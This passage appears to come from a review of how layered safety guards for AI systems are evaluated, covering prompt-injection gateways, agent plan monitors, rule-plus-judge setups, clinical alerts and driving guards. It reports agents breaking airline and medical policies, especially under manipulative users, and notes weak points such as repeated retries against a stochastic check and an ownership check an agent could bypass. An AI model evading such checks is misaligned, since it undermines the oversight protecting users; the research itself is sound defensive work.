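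The format of the test cases can have a similar effect. In their audit of an earlier gateway called CASCADE, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that about two thirds of the 5,000 test texts used one of five fixed templates, and that the template alone revealed whether a text was an attack. When they compared the same texts with and without the templates, the templates raised the share of attacks detected from 86% to 98% and cut the false alarm rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

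Near-copies also make a test look larger than it is. BARBICAN's 25,000 prompts form 21,807 groups when prompts with nearly the same wording are counted together. A McNemar test of the effect of switching off BARBICAN's memory of stored examples gave a p-value of 0.018, but treating each group as a unit raised it to 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Questions on the same subject can have a similar effect. In Kotawala's analysis of a language-model leaderboard, four of the nine gaps between neighboring models were too small for the test to resolve reliably. Adjusting for questions from the same subject raised that number to six.

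### When "off" has several meanings

Switching off a veto rule that runs last leaves the classifier's verdict in place. The effect of switching off the classifier depends on how the system handles a missing verdict. In the strict union described earlier, the system withholds every case. With a rule floor, it falls back on the rules alone. The same experiment would therefore give very different estimates of what the classifier contributes.

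BARBICAN has this problem in the middle of the system. Its early stages compare each prompt with known patterns and examples, settle most prompts, and send the uncertain ones to a small learned classifier, the *arbitrator*. In the main test, 7,453 prompts reached it. The gateway withholds any prompt the arbitrator classifies as malicious, and permits one classified as benign only if it also passes hand-written release rules. The arbitrator classified 1,342 prompts as benign, and the release rules let 12 of them through.

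Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the arbitrator's contribution in four ways.

- **Deletion** switches the component off.
- **Constant substitution** keeps the component's place in the system but replaces all its answers with the same fixed answer.
- **Repair** corrects a fault in the component.
- **Transplant** puts a different, separately tested component in its place.

| Operation on the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
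|---|---|
| Deletion, with its prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
| Deletion, with its prompts left without a verdict | 135 |
| Deletion, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant | 16 |

The three deletions remove the same classifier, but the largest number of changes is 56 times the smallest. In the version with 674 changes, the 7,453 prompts skipped the rule that withholds unresolved cases. A later stage blocked 6,767 of them anyway, and the gateway permitted the other 686. It had already permitted 12 of these with the arbitrator on, which leaves 674 changes. Most of these changes therefore came from bypassing the rule rather than from losing the arbitrator's judgment, though an ordinary ablation table would show them all as the arbitrator's effect.

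Constant substitution avoids this because it leaves every other part of the gateway in place. Of the prompts that reached the arbitrator, the gateway permitted none when the answer was fixed at "malicious" and 152 when it was fixed at "benign." The arbitrator's answer did not affect the outcome for any other prompt, so no classifier in that position could have changed more than 152 decisions.

All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have prevented any overblocks. It could only have matched a line of code that always returns "malicious", which made 12 fewer errors than the real arbitrator.

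The repair confirms this. A wrong setting had garbled the text before it reached the arbitrator. After the setting was corrected, the arbitrator scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 86% of the time, up from 39%, where guessing would achieve 50%. But the gateway as a whole became slightly worse, with 48 new errors and 7 corrected ones. The repaired arbitrator labelled prompts "benign" about twice as often. Almost 97% of the prompts that reached it were attacks, so even a fairly good classifier would usually be wrong when it labelled one "benign", and the release rules let 53 of these prompts through instead of 12.

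For the transplant, the researchers used Prompt Guard 2, a stronger public classifier. It correctly classified 202 prompts as benign, but the release rules allowed none of them through. The scarcity of harmless prompts does not fully explain this, because in the independent records, more than half of the texts that reached the arbitrator were harmless. The gateway withheld all 114 of those that Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified as benign.

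The classifier's influence depended more on its position in the system than on its accuracy. The same classifier had far more influence in an earlier stage, which helps determine which prompts reach the arbitrator. There it changed 1,015 decisions and reduced both kinds of error.

Deletion does not always mislead. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a gateway built from public classifiers, in which about half of the prompts that reached the arbitrator were attacks and the release rules were more permissive. Deletion changed 1,288 or 2,253 decisions, depending on how "off" was defined, and substitution showed that the arbitrator could change 2,009. The arbitrator was worth having in this case because it made 519 fewer errors than the better of the two fixed answers.

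BARBICAN is a single system that the researchers built themselves, but they found a similar limit in SafeHarness, another team's defense. SafeHarness runs a language model only after a text pattern has matched, and the match alone is enough to raise a flag, so the model's answer cannot change whether a flag is raised. The model may still be useful because it also rewrites the text that the agent receives, but an ablation that counts flags cannot measure that.

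Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also looked at how 19 layered defenses against prompt injection were evaluated. For 16 of them, the developers measured the contributions of parts by removing or isolating them. None tried a constant answer, and only one fully explained what happened to the cases that a removed part would have judged. This was not a systematic review, but it suggests that many published ablation figures are hard to interpret.

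The researchers recommend that a report on such a system include:

- the share of attacks among the cases that reach a component, how many of those cases its "benign" verdict can release, and how many of the releasable cases are harmless
- what happened to the component's cases when it was off, and which outcomes count as a block
- the results with the component's answer fixed at "malicious" and at "benign," alongside every deletion, and a transplant if a stronger component is available.

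These figures can change when another part of the system does. In an earlier version of BARBICAN, a "benign" verdict from the arbitrator could release 4,735 prompts, 3,309 of them harmless. At that time, the gateway's memory of examples still contained entries from the test data. After the developers removed those entries, the arbitrator could no longer release any harmless prompts, although its role had not changed.

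To catch such changes, the researchers built an automatic check that repeats the constant substitution for each new version of the software. They tested it on 42 variants of the simulated gateway after planting a fault that stopped the release rules from permitting anything. The check found the fault in all 42. A comparison of overall errors before and after the fault found it in 20, and a monitor that measured only the arbitrator's quality found it in none, because the arbitrator had not changed. The monitor was better at finding faults inside the arbitrator.

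## Measured effects on single decisions

The simplest way to test a rule layer is to present cases one at a time and end each case at the verdict. Six publications from 2026 report such tests, but only three give enough detail to count unsafe positives and overblocks with and without the rules.

### An agent that pays invoices

The largest effect comes from one team's invoice-payment agent at the October 2026 hackathon. The agent combined a small language model, Apertus, with a set of code checks, and held an invoice if either flagged it. In a test on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should not be paid, the model alone paid 178 of those 300, the code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's published files and did not rerun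 the test.

The checks stopped 178 wrong payments and delayed an additional five legitimate ones. Accuracy rose from 64% to 98.6%. The checks would be worth having even if a wrong payment were only 3% as bad as a delayed one.

An earlier run was less impressive. Before the team added its later checks, it tested the agent blind on another set of invoices.

| Wrongly paid by | Main test | Blind run, fewer checks |
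|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 of 300 (59%) | 337 of 600 (56%) |
| Code checks alone | 89 of 300 (30%) | 174 of 600 (29%) |
| Both together | 0 of 300 (0%) | 29 of 600 (4.8%) |

The model and the checks each did about equally well alone on both sets, so the difference comes from the invoices that both missed. In the main test, the checks stopped all 178 invoices that the model would have paid, but in the blind run they stopped 308 of 337 (91%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% intervals for the combined system (0 to 1.3% and 3.4 to 6.9%) do not overlap.

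If the team wrote its later checks to catch mistakes it had already seen, the score of zero is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new kinds of fraud. The later checks may also have made the agent better at handling new invoices. The checks and the invoices changed together, so only a new blind run of the final version could distinguish these explanations. Until then, 4.8% is a safer figure to plan with than zero.

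Even in the blind run, the model and the checks complemented each other. Together they paid 29 of the 600 invoices. They would have paid about 98 if the checks had been as likely to miss the invoices that the model missed as any others.

Fixing known mistakes can also help with new cases. Handschuh and colleagues tested a telephone-triage system in which rules choose the questions and a language model evaluates the answers. The system was initially right in 243 of 280 runs. After the researchers corrected the single fault behind its errors, it was right in 278 of 280 runs, and then in 199 of 200 runs with new simulated callers.

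### The plans of software agents

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a monitor that checks a software agent's plan before any step runs. Nine rules flag problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspending. A small statistical model also estimates the plan's risk from nine features, such as its length and whether it deletes anything. The monitor can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back for revision. Every outcome except "allow" counts here as withholding.

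In a test on 128 synthetic plans, the risk score alone permitted 64 of the 103 unsafe plans and withheld none of the 25 safe ones. With the rules added, the monitor permitted 6 unsafe plans and withheld one safe one. The rules alone withheld just as many plans, so the score helped only in choosing between the stricter outcomes. It changed 35 plans from "confirm" to "block," and "block" was correct for all 35.

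The comparison makes the rules look better than they are. When Hossain and colleagues retrained the same kind of model on the same nine features to separate safe plans from unsafe ones, it caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans, as many as the rules did. They attribute the weak result without rules to the limits of a single risk score, but the more likely cause is the threshold of 0.70 that the deployed score had to reach before the monitor acted. Three other learned classifiers, which also used details of the agent's commands, caught 97 unsafe plans with no false alarms. A small neural network caught all 103, but its published precision implies that it flagged all 128 plans.

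The researchers generated these plans from their own templates. The same monitor did much worse on two other tests.

| Test of the full monitor | Unsafe positives | Overblocks |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic plans | 6 of 103 (6%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Plans written without the rules' vocabulary | 23 of 165 (14%) | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| AgentHarm, a public benchmark | 52 of 176 (30%) | 120 of 176 (68%) |

On AgentHarm, the monitor withheld 70% of the harmful tasks and 68% of the harmless ones, based on counts derived from the published precision and recall, so it barely distinguished between them. Hossain and colleagues explain that the benchmark pairs harmful and harmless tasks that use the same tools. The paired tasks differ in the user's request, which the monitor did not receive. No threshold or extra rule could have fixed this without giving the monitor more information.

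### Rules and a learned judge

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested the reverse order, adding a learned judge after a set of rules. Yang's program checks an agent's commands, file operations and web requests against 170 rules and returns "allow," "warn," "block" or "review." An action marked "warn" still runs, while one marked "review" is held for a person. In the combined version, a "block" from the rules is final. Otherwise, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, also judges the action, and the program uses the stricter of the two verdicts.

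Yang ran both versions on two sets of scenarios, one of 300 and one of 630. Adding the judge cut the share of dangerous actions permitted from 5.4% to 0.8% on the smaller set and from 6.4% to 0.3% on the larger one. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0% on the smaller set and from 95.4% to 90.5% on the larger one.

Yang says the extra false alarms outweighed the extra catches because both sets contain more safe actions than dangerous ones. The class counts contradict this explanation. The smaller set is almost even, with 133 safe and 129 dangerous actions, and the larger set has 188 safe and 344 dangerous ones.

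| | 300 scenarios, rules | 300 scenarios, rules and judge | 630 scenarios, rules | 630 scenarios, rules and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions flagged | 3 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Dangerous actions permitted | 7 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Other wrong verdicts | 5 | 23 | 3 | 50 |
| All wrong verdicts | 15 | 36 | 29 | 60 |

On the larger set, the judge prevented 21 unsafe positives and flagged only five more safe actions. Accuracy still fell by five points because the "other" row rose by 47. This row contains wrong verdicts on the 98 actions that deserved a warning, along with any dangerous actions that the program sent for review instead of blocking. At most 21 of the 47 can be dangerous actions that the judge newly sent for review, so at least 26 are wrong verdicts on actions that deserved a warning.

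The judge can only make a verdict stricter, so an action that was correctly given a warning and then a wrong verdict must have moved to "review" or "block" and no longer ran. These cases are overblocks if a warned action should go ahead, as Yang's definitions imply. The published false-positive rate excludes them because it covers only actions labeled "allow." It also counts a warning on a safe action as a false positive, even though the action still runs.

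Yang finds that the judge is too strict because it has no information about the project's policies, so it often escalates routine commands such as copying files to a test server. Yang recommends using the rules and the judge together where a missed danger would be very harmful, and the rules alone for everyday programming. That advice is sound, but the judge interrupts more work than one would expect from the false-positive rate.

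In the same results, adding the rules to the DeepSeek-V3 judge reduced the number of dangerous actions permitted in the larger set from 6 of 344 to 1, while the number of safe actions flagged rose from 6 to 9. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 90.5%, but almost all of that gain came from the "other" row, where wrong verdicts fell from 82 to 50, so a system with only two outcomes would have gained very little accuracy.

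One person wrote the rules, the scenarios and the labels. When a scenario in the larger set exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang states that the results do not measure performance on unseen cases.

In Yang's other ablations, the measured effect of a component depended on the test cases. One component decodes disguised commands before the rules are applied. Switching it off made no difference on the smaller set, which contains few such commands, but raised the number of dangerous actions permitted on the larger set from 22 to 54. Another component checks for attacks spread over several steps, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it away. Switching that off changed nothing on either set, because the test presented every action alone.

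### The comparable results

The invoice agent and the two monitors allow a direct comparison between a learned component alone and the same component with rules.

| Test | Unsafe positives | Overblocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, main test | 178 → 0 of 300 | 2 → 7 of 200 | 64.0% → 98.6% |
| Invoices, blind run | 337 → 29 of 600 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, synthetic plans | 64 → 6 of 103 | 0 → 1 of 25 | 50.0% → 94.5% |
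| Yang, 300 scenarios | 3 → 1 of 129 | 10 → 12 of 133 | 82.3% → 88.0% |
| Yang, 630 scenarios | 6 → 1 of 344 | 6 → 9 of 188 | 85.1% → 90.5% |

In Yang's rows, an overblock is a safe action that received any verdict other than "allow," and a verdict counts as accurate only if it exactly matches the correct one. The rules prevented only two unsafe positives in one row and five in the other, because the judge had left few to prevent.

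### Scores that hide the errors

A single summary score can make an important rule look unimportant. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks treatment recommendations for lung cancer. The program consists entirely of rules, so its ablation measures parts of a rule set rather than rules added to a classifier. It labels each recommendation "supported," "partially supported," "unsupported" or "insufficient information." "Partially supported" means that the drug suits the tumor but a cancer specialist should review the choice first, for example because the patient is very frail.

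The researchers tested the program on 500 synthetic cases, 60 of which were partially supported. They also gave it a Safety Score from 0 to 100, a weighted sum of six measures.

| Part removed | Correct labels lost | Safety Score points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on frail patients | 56 | 4.6 |
| Detector of missing information | 52 | 17.3 |
| Module that refers cases to a specialist | 0 | 13.7 |
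| Check that the drug matches the tumor | 180 | 55.0 |

Removing the rule on frail patients lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 80.0%. The full program had recognized 56 of the 60 partially supported cases, so this rule was probably responsible for all 56. The score barely changed because these cases count for only 5 of its 100 points. Missing information counts for 20, so removing its detector lowered the score by almost four times as much, although it caused slightly fewer wrong labels.

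Removing the referral module left accuracy at 91.2%, because the module does not change any label. The program did lose all 13.7 of the points it had earned, out of a possible 20, for referring the right cases. This loss follows from the scoring formula and does not show whether the referrals helped anyone.

Language models could get a high Safety Score even when many of their labels were wrong. GPT-4o, given retrieved evidence and step-by-step instructions, had a Safety Score of 90.9 but an accuracy of 55.4%. The rule-based program had a Safety Score of 92.4 and an accuracy of 91.2%.

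That comparison favors the rules, because the benchmark's labels and the program's rules come from the same design and the same database of evidence. When the researchers removed five genetic profiles from the program's database, accuracy on the 165 affected cases was only 47.9%. The missing profiles caused overblocks instead of unsafe positives. The program still caught every planned safety violation, but it labeled many sound recommendations "insufficient information."

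The labels are also open to dispute. Two cancer specialists reviewed 50 of the cases. One agreed with every label and the other with 34. The second agreed with only one of the ten "insufficient information" labels, often because the tumor's genetic findings seemed enough to judge the drug. By that specialist's standard, withholding many of these recommendations would be an overblock.

Averages over several tests can be similarly misleading. The classifier in *GLiGuard* judges whether a prompt is safe and separately predicts categories of harm. A veto rule changes "safe" to "unsafe" if the classifier predicts any harmful category. The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

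| Prompt benchmark | Classifier's safety verdict alone | With the veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 |

The average rose by 0.7 points because of SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which consist largely of clearly harmful prompts and so give a veto rule few chances to overblock. On the other three benchmarks, the average fell by about 1.5 points. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how many harmless prompts it is applied to. A second veto rule, based on predicted tricks for getting around safeguards, further raised the scores on the two harmful sets but lowered the overall average to 87.3.

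On language model responses, the first rule left the average unchanged at 82.7. It raised the HarmBench score by 2.1 points and lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks by smaller amounts.

Both rules use the classifier's predictions, so they can catch only prompts on which those predictions conflict. The developers chose the final rule by comparing averages on the same benchmarks they used for their main results. They published no error counts, so readers cannot calculate how many harmful prompts the rule stopped for each harmless one it stopped.

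### Messages from patients

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each message and found signs of a medical or other safety hazard in 165 of them.

For use without a clinician, the researchers required a tool to catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of the harmless messages. No tool or combination met both requirements.

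| Tool | Hazards missed, of 165 | Harmless messages flagged, of 1,835 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 155 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 116 | 237 |
| GPT-5.5 | 112 | 252 |
| XGBoost, a learned classifier | 95 | 507 |
| Logistic regression, a learned classifier | 5 | 1,665 |

The rules, which searched for keywords and patterns, caught only 10 of the 165 hazards. Everyday language may be part of the reason, since 59% of the messages contained colloquial expressions, compared with 20% of a set of test messages written by physicians. Even if Claude had missed all 10 of the hazards the rules caught, using the rules to veto its verdicts would still have left 106 hazards undetected.

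Some of the added guardrails made the system more permissive. One combination had four parts: safety instructions for Claude, a content filter, similar past messages with their correct labels, and a learned classifier that screened messages first. The content filter removed no messages in this test. Adding the past messages reduced Claude's false alarms from 237 to 151, but it also reduced the hazards caught from 49 to 36. The combination raised an alarm only if both Claude and the classifier flagged a message, so the classifier could release messages that Claude had flagged. The combination could therefore catch at most those 36 hazards, or 22%.

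Two arrangements met a different target, which required catching at least 80% of hazards but let clinicians review every alert. The better one caught 93.9%, but it sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. Choosing the same share of messages at random would have caught about 88% of hazards.

A program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 91.75%, higher than any of the 13 tools.

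The messages came from one care network, whose patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid nationally. Each tool also received only a single message and could not ask questions. Results could differ in another population or in a conversation.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Veto rules cannot add unsafe positives, so a reduction in unsafe positives is not in itself a finding about the rules. The useful measure is the share of the classifier's unsafe positives that the rules stop. This share was 100% in the main invoice test, 91% in the blind run and 91% for the synthetic plans, but at most 9% with Claude and the patient messages.

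The high shares came from tests with synthetic cases, where the danger usually appeared in something a rule could check directly, such as a missing permission. The low share came from real free-text messages. Similarly, CoreSense's rules worked well with correct labels and poorly with unreliable readings of video. The evidence supports using rules for dangers definable from facts reliably available to the program, but gives much less reason to expect rules to catch what a model misses in ordinary language.

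A single average would hide this difference. Across the tests in the table of comparable results, excluding the blind run, the rules cut unsafe positives from 251 to 8, a fall of 97%. The size of that fall mostly reflects how weak the learned components were on the invoices and the synthetic plans, where they alone had permitted more than half of the unsafe cases. Those tests account for 236 of the 243 prevented errors.

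The outcomes also differ in kind, since "withheld" can mean an unpaid invoice, a request for confirmation or a message passed to a clinician, each with different consequences. Unsafe cases made up 80% of the synthetic plans but 8% of the patient messages, which affects both accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct. Applying the pooled 97% reduction to the patient messages would predict that rules cut Claude's 116 missed hazards to about 4, but the rules in that study could not have cut them below 106.

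## What happens after a case is blocked

The error counts so far don't include what happens after a case is withheld, but something usually follows. The system can give the reason and accept another attempt, switch to a safe default, stop, or refer the case to a person. Depending on which it does, the same veto can delay a task by a few seconds or cause it to fail.

### How a retry turns an overblock into a delay

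The hospital's veto rule stopped 15 unsafe orders and 25 safe ones, which lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 92.5%. Suppose the program now shows the doctor that it withheld drug B because the patient takes drug A, and rechecks the order if the doctor resubmits it. In 20 of the 25 safe cases, the medication list was out of date. In each of these, the doctor confirms that the patient stopped taking A months ago, corrects the list and resubmits the order, which goes through. The doctors do not resubmit the other five, or the 45 safe orders that the classifier withheld without giving a reason.

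| | Wrong first verdicts | Wrong final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 65 | 65 |
| With the rule, no retry | 75 | 75 |
| With the rule and a retry | 75 | 55 |

The first verdict is still right only 92.5% of the time, but 94.5% of cases now end correctly, which is better than the classifier alone. If retries resolve *r* of the rule's *c* overblocks, final accuracy changes by (*b* − *c* + *r*)/*N*. Here the rule matches the classifier's accuracy once the doctors resolve 10 of the 25 overblocks.

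More rules are also worth keeping when blocking a safe order does less harm. When only 100 of 100,000 orders are unsafe, the rule stops 15 unsafe orders and 2,775 safe ones. If letting an unsafe order through is 20 times as bad as losing a safe one, stopping 15 unsafe orders justifies losing at most 300 safe ones, so the rule does more harm than good. But if every safe order goes through on a retry, and the delay is a tenth as bad as losing the order, the 2,775 delays are only as bad as losing 277.5 orders, and the rule is slightly better than no rule.

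Retries matter most in long tasks. Suppose a software agent needs 20 safe steps to finish a task, and a guard has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking each one. If any block ends the task, the agent finishes 36% of its tasks. If nine in ten blocks lead to a successful retry, it finishes 90%.

Letting requesters resubmit blocked requests also gives unsafe requests another chance. This matters when a check relies on a model's interpretation of a text, which can vary between attempts. If such a check misses 5% of disguised attacks, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through. Designers can limit the number of attempts, but they also have to prevent requesters from deleting the fact that triggered the rule.

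### Retries by software agents

In 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured how rule checks affect task success. Their "symbolic guardrails" are mostly short pieces of ordinary code that run when a language-model agent calls a tool. For example, before the agent cancels an airline ticket, the code checks that the customer owns it. If a call breaks a rule, the code rejects it and returns a message explaining why, and the agent can then try something else.

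The study used three benchmarks, in which agents handled airline bookings (τ²-Bench), operated a car by voice (CAR-bench) and worked with medical records (MedAgentBench). The agent's instructions always contained the full policy. In one version, they were the only safeguard, and the checks recorded violations without blocking anything. In the other, code enforced the rules.

| Test | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, instructions only | Task success, instructions only → enforced |
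|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users, GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | Not measured |

The violation rate was highest, at 78%, when manipulative users dealt with an agent that had general-purpose web tools instead of eight specific ones.

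OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) broke the airline rules much less often than its GPT-4o (May 2024). OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better still.

With enforcement, the violation rate was zero in every test because the researchers counted only violations that the code could check and block. The informative results are how often agents broke the rules without enforcement and how many tasks they completed with it.

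Task success did not fall in any test. The gains for the car and for medical records were statistically significant, but the airline gains could be due to chance. With GPT-5, the airline gain was one task out of 50. The medical agent with general-purpose tools completed 64% of its tasks without enforcement and 67% with it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

After reading the agents' transcripts, the researchers suggested that a block stops the agent from ending the task with a wrong action and that the message then helps it find a permitted one. They did not test blocks without messages, so how much the message helps is unknown. A block alone may sometimes be enough, such as when a customer demands a refund on a nonrefundable ticket and the agent should not issue one.

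In the enforced version, six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools also required additional information, such as the customer's ID, which may have made the agent more careful. This cannot explain the result for the car, where success rose the most, because the car's tools required nothing extra.

The ticket check compares the recorded owner with an ID that the agent supplies. If the agent can look up the owner and enter that ID, the check will pass for the wrong customer. A stricter design would take the ID from the login system.

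### What code could not enforce

The three policies contained 126 relevant requirements, and the researchers judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) of them. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as comparing two values or asking the user to confirm.

The other 26% fell into four groups:

- **Style**, such as staying neutral in tone.
- **Accuracy**, such as not inventing information.
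- **Procedure**, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense**, such as judging whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

Developers can make some of these rules enforceable by changing them. They could split the booking process into separate stages, or block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation." But the compensation rule would then cause overblocks, because it would reject a customer who asked for the same thing in a full sentence. A message telling the customer what to type would turn most of these overblocks into delays.

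The 74% applies to agents with narrow jobs and explicit policies. The share was 94% for the car but 60% for medical records, where the researchers had a language model write the policy because the benchmark had none. They also reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for agents and found that 49 gave the agent no safety policy and only seven had requirements precise enough to check.

### When the guard can only stop

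A guard that cannot get a better proposal may only be able to order a stop. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for a neural network that drives a simulated car. Five rules limit the throttle, brake and steering, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp turns at speed. If the network's command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the closest command that satisfies every limit.

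The guard is therefore a narrow correction layer. It can brake or reduce the steering angle, but it cannot plan a way around an obstacle. Unlike the software agents, the network receives no message about what was wrong with its command.

| Share of routes with | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
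| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Collisions with pedestrians fell the most, by 53%, but the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. In one example, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. None of its options satisfied the rules, so the guard kept the car stopped until time ran out.

The guard helped in unfamiliar scenes. On routes with unusual objects and layouts, it raised the share of routes completed successfully from 70.7% to 81.3%. On matching routes with familiar objects, the share fell from 93.3% to 92.3%, and on another benchmark of familiar situations it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. When the network already drives well, the guard has few errors to prevent and can still slow the car needlessly.

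Trading collisions for stalled routes raised the benchmark's main score by only 0.6% on the unfamiliar routes, because the score penalizes both. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That is reasonable when the car stops somewhere safe, but a car that stops in the oncoming lane may still be in danger.

The researchers ran the guarded version themselves but took the scores for the network alone from a public leaderboard. Both used the same network, but differences between the runs could account for part of the smaller changes.

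### Adjusting an action or using a default

A robot can sometimes continue with a modified version of a forbidden action. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) converts written laboratory safety rules into checks on a simulated robot. Some checks block dangerous actions, such as mixing incompatible chemicals. An action filter instead limits the arm's speed and keeps its joints away from the ends of their range, so the arm can keep working.

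The researchers tested the parts on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behavior, with 30 attempts per version. With all the parts on, the robot's success rate rose from 10% to 40%. Collisions fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per attempt, and rule violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6. The average time per attempt rose from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds.

The action filter alone raised success to 30% and cut violations to 0.9. A component that only scored risk left success at 10%, as expected, since it mainly flags danger. The difference between 30% and 40% is three attempts, too few to show that the other parts raised success beyond what the filter achieved alone. The violation count is weaker evidence than the collision count, because the program that counted violations used the same kind of compiled rules as the guard.

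In other systems, a simpler program can take over, as Saxena and colleagues propose for the learned parts of an operating system. Their example is LinnOS, which uses a learned model to predict whether a storage drive will respond slowly, so it can send the request to another copy of the data. Once a second, a guardrail checks how often the model has sent requests to a slow drive by mistake. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail switches the model off and the system returns to its default method. In their demonstration, average waiting times fell after the switch.

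This guardrail allows some mistakes and responds to their rate instead of vetoing individual decisions, which suits errors that cause only a short wait. A hospital could not handle fatal drug orders this way. The approach also requires a default that can take over immediately, as many older operating-system methods can because they need little information about past events.

Saxena and colleagues warn that when several guardrails monitor different properties, correcting one violation may cause another, so the system keeps oscillating between them. Their sample rule for LinnOS avoids this only because it never switches the model back on.

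### Referral to a person

Hospitals have for decades used software that prompts users to reconsider a decision. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes between a *soft stop*, which users can usually dismiss by acknowledging it, and a *hard stop*, which prevents them from continuing or requires a substantial step first, such as consulting a pharmacist.

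The difference has a large effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often each of three alert levels in one hospital's system led to an interception.

| Alert level | Alerts | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different kinds of problems, so differences in their force do not explain the whole gap. Still, a rule that only produces a reminder can fire tens of thousands of times with almost no effect.

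*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Many alerts are false alarms, so an override can be appropriate. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The override rate alone therefore does not show whether people are correcting the rules or ignoring them.

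Frequent false alarms can lead reviewers to dismiss valid alerts too. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may be higher. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right 92.7% of the time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss alerts that could prevent harm.

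Most of this evidence concerns alerts shown to the person who wrote the order and wants it to go through. A pharmacist who reviews someone else's order may be more careful, so the figures may overstate the problem for an independent reviewer.

### How a large queue weakens the safeguard

Suppose the hospital refers the 40 orders that its rule matches, 15 of them unsafe, to the pharmacist instead of withholding them. If the pharmacist judges every order correctly, the program prevents 15 unsafe positives without adding any overblocks. If the pharmacist has stopped reading the referrals and approves 90% of them, the program prevents only one or two unsafe positives.

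If the program refers only orders that the classifier permitted, a reviewer's careless approval only cancels the rule's benefit. If it also refers orders that the classifier would have withheld, careless approval can let unsafe ones through, as a bad release rule would.

People appear less likely to accept an alert when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

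Clinicians' total number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over time. This suggests the problem was repetition and many reminders at once, not a heavy schedule or the age of an alert. However, the study was observational, and Ancker and colleagues cite an influential earlier review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

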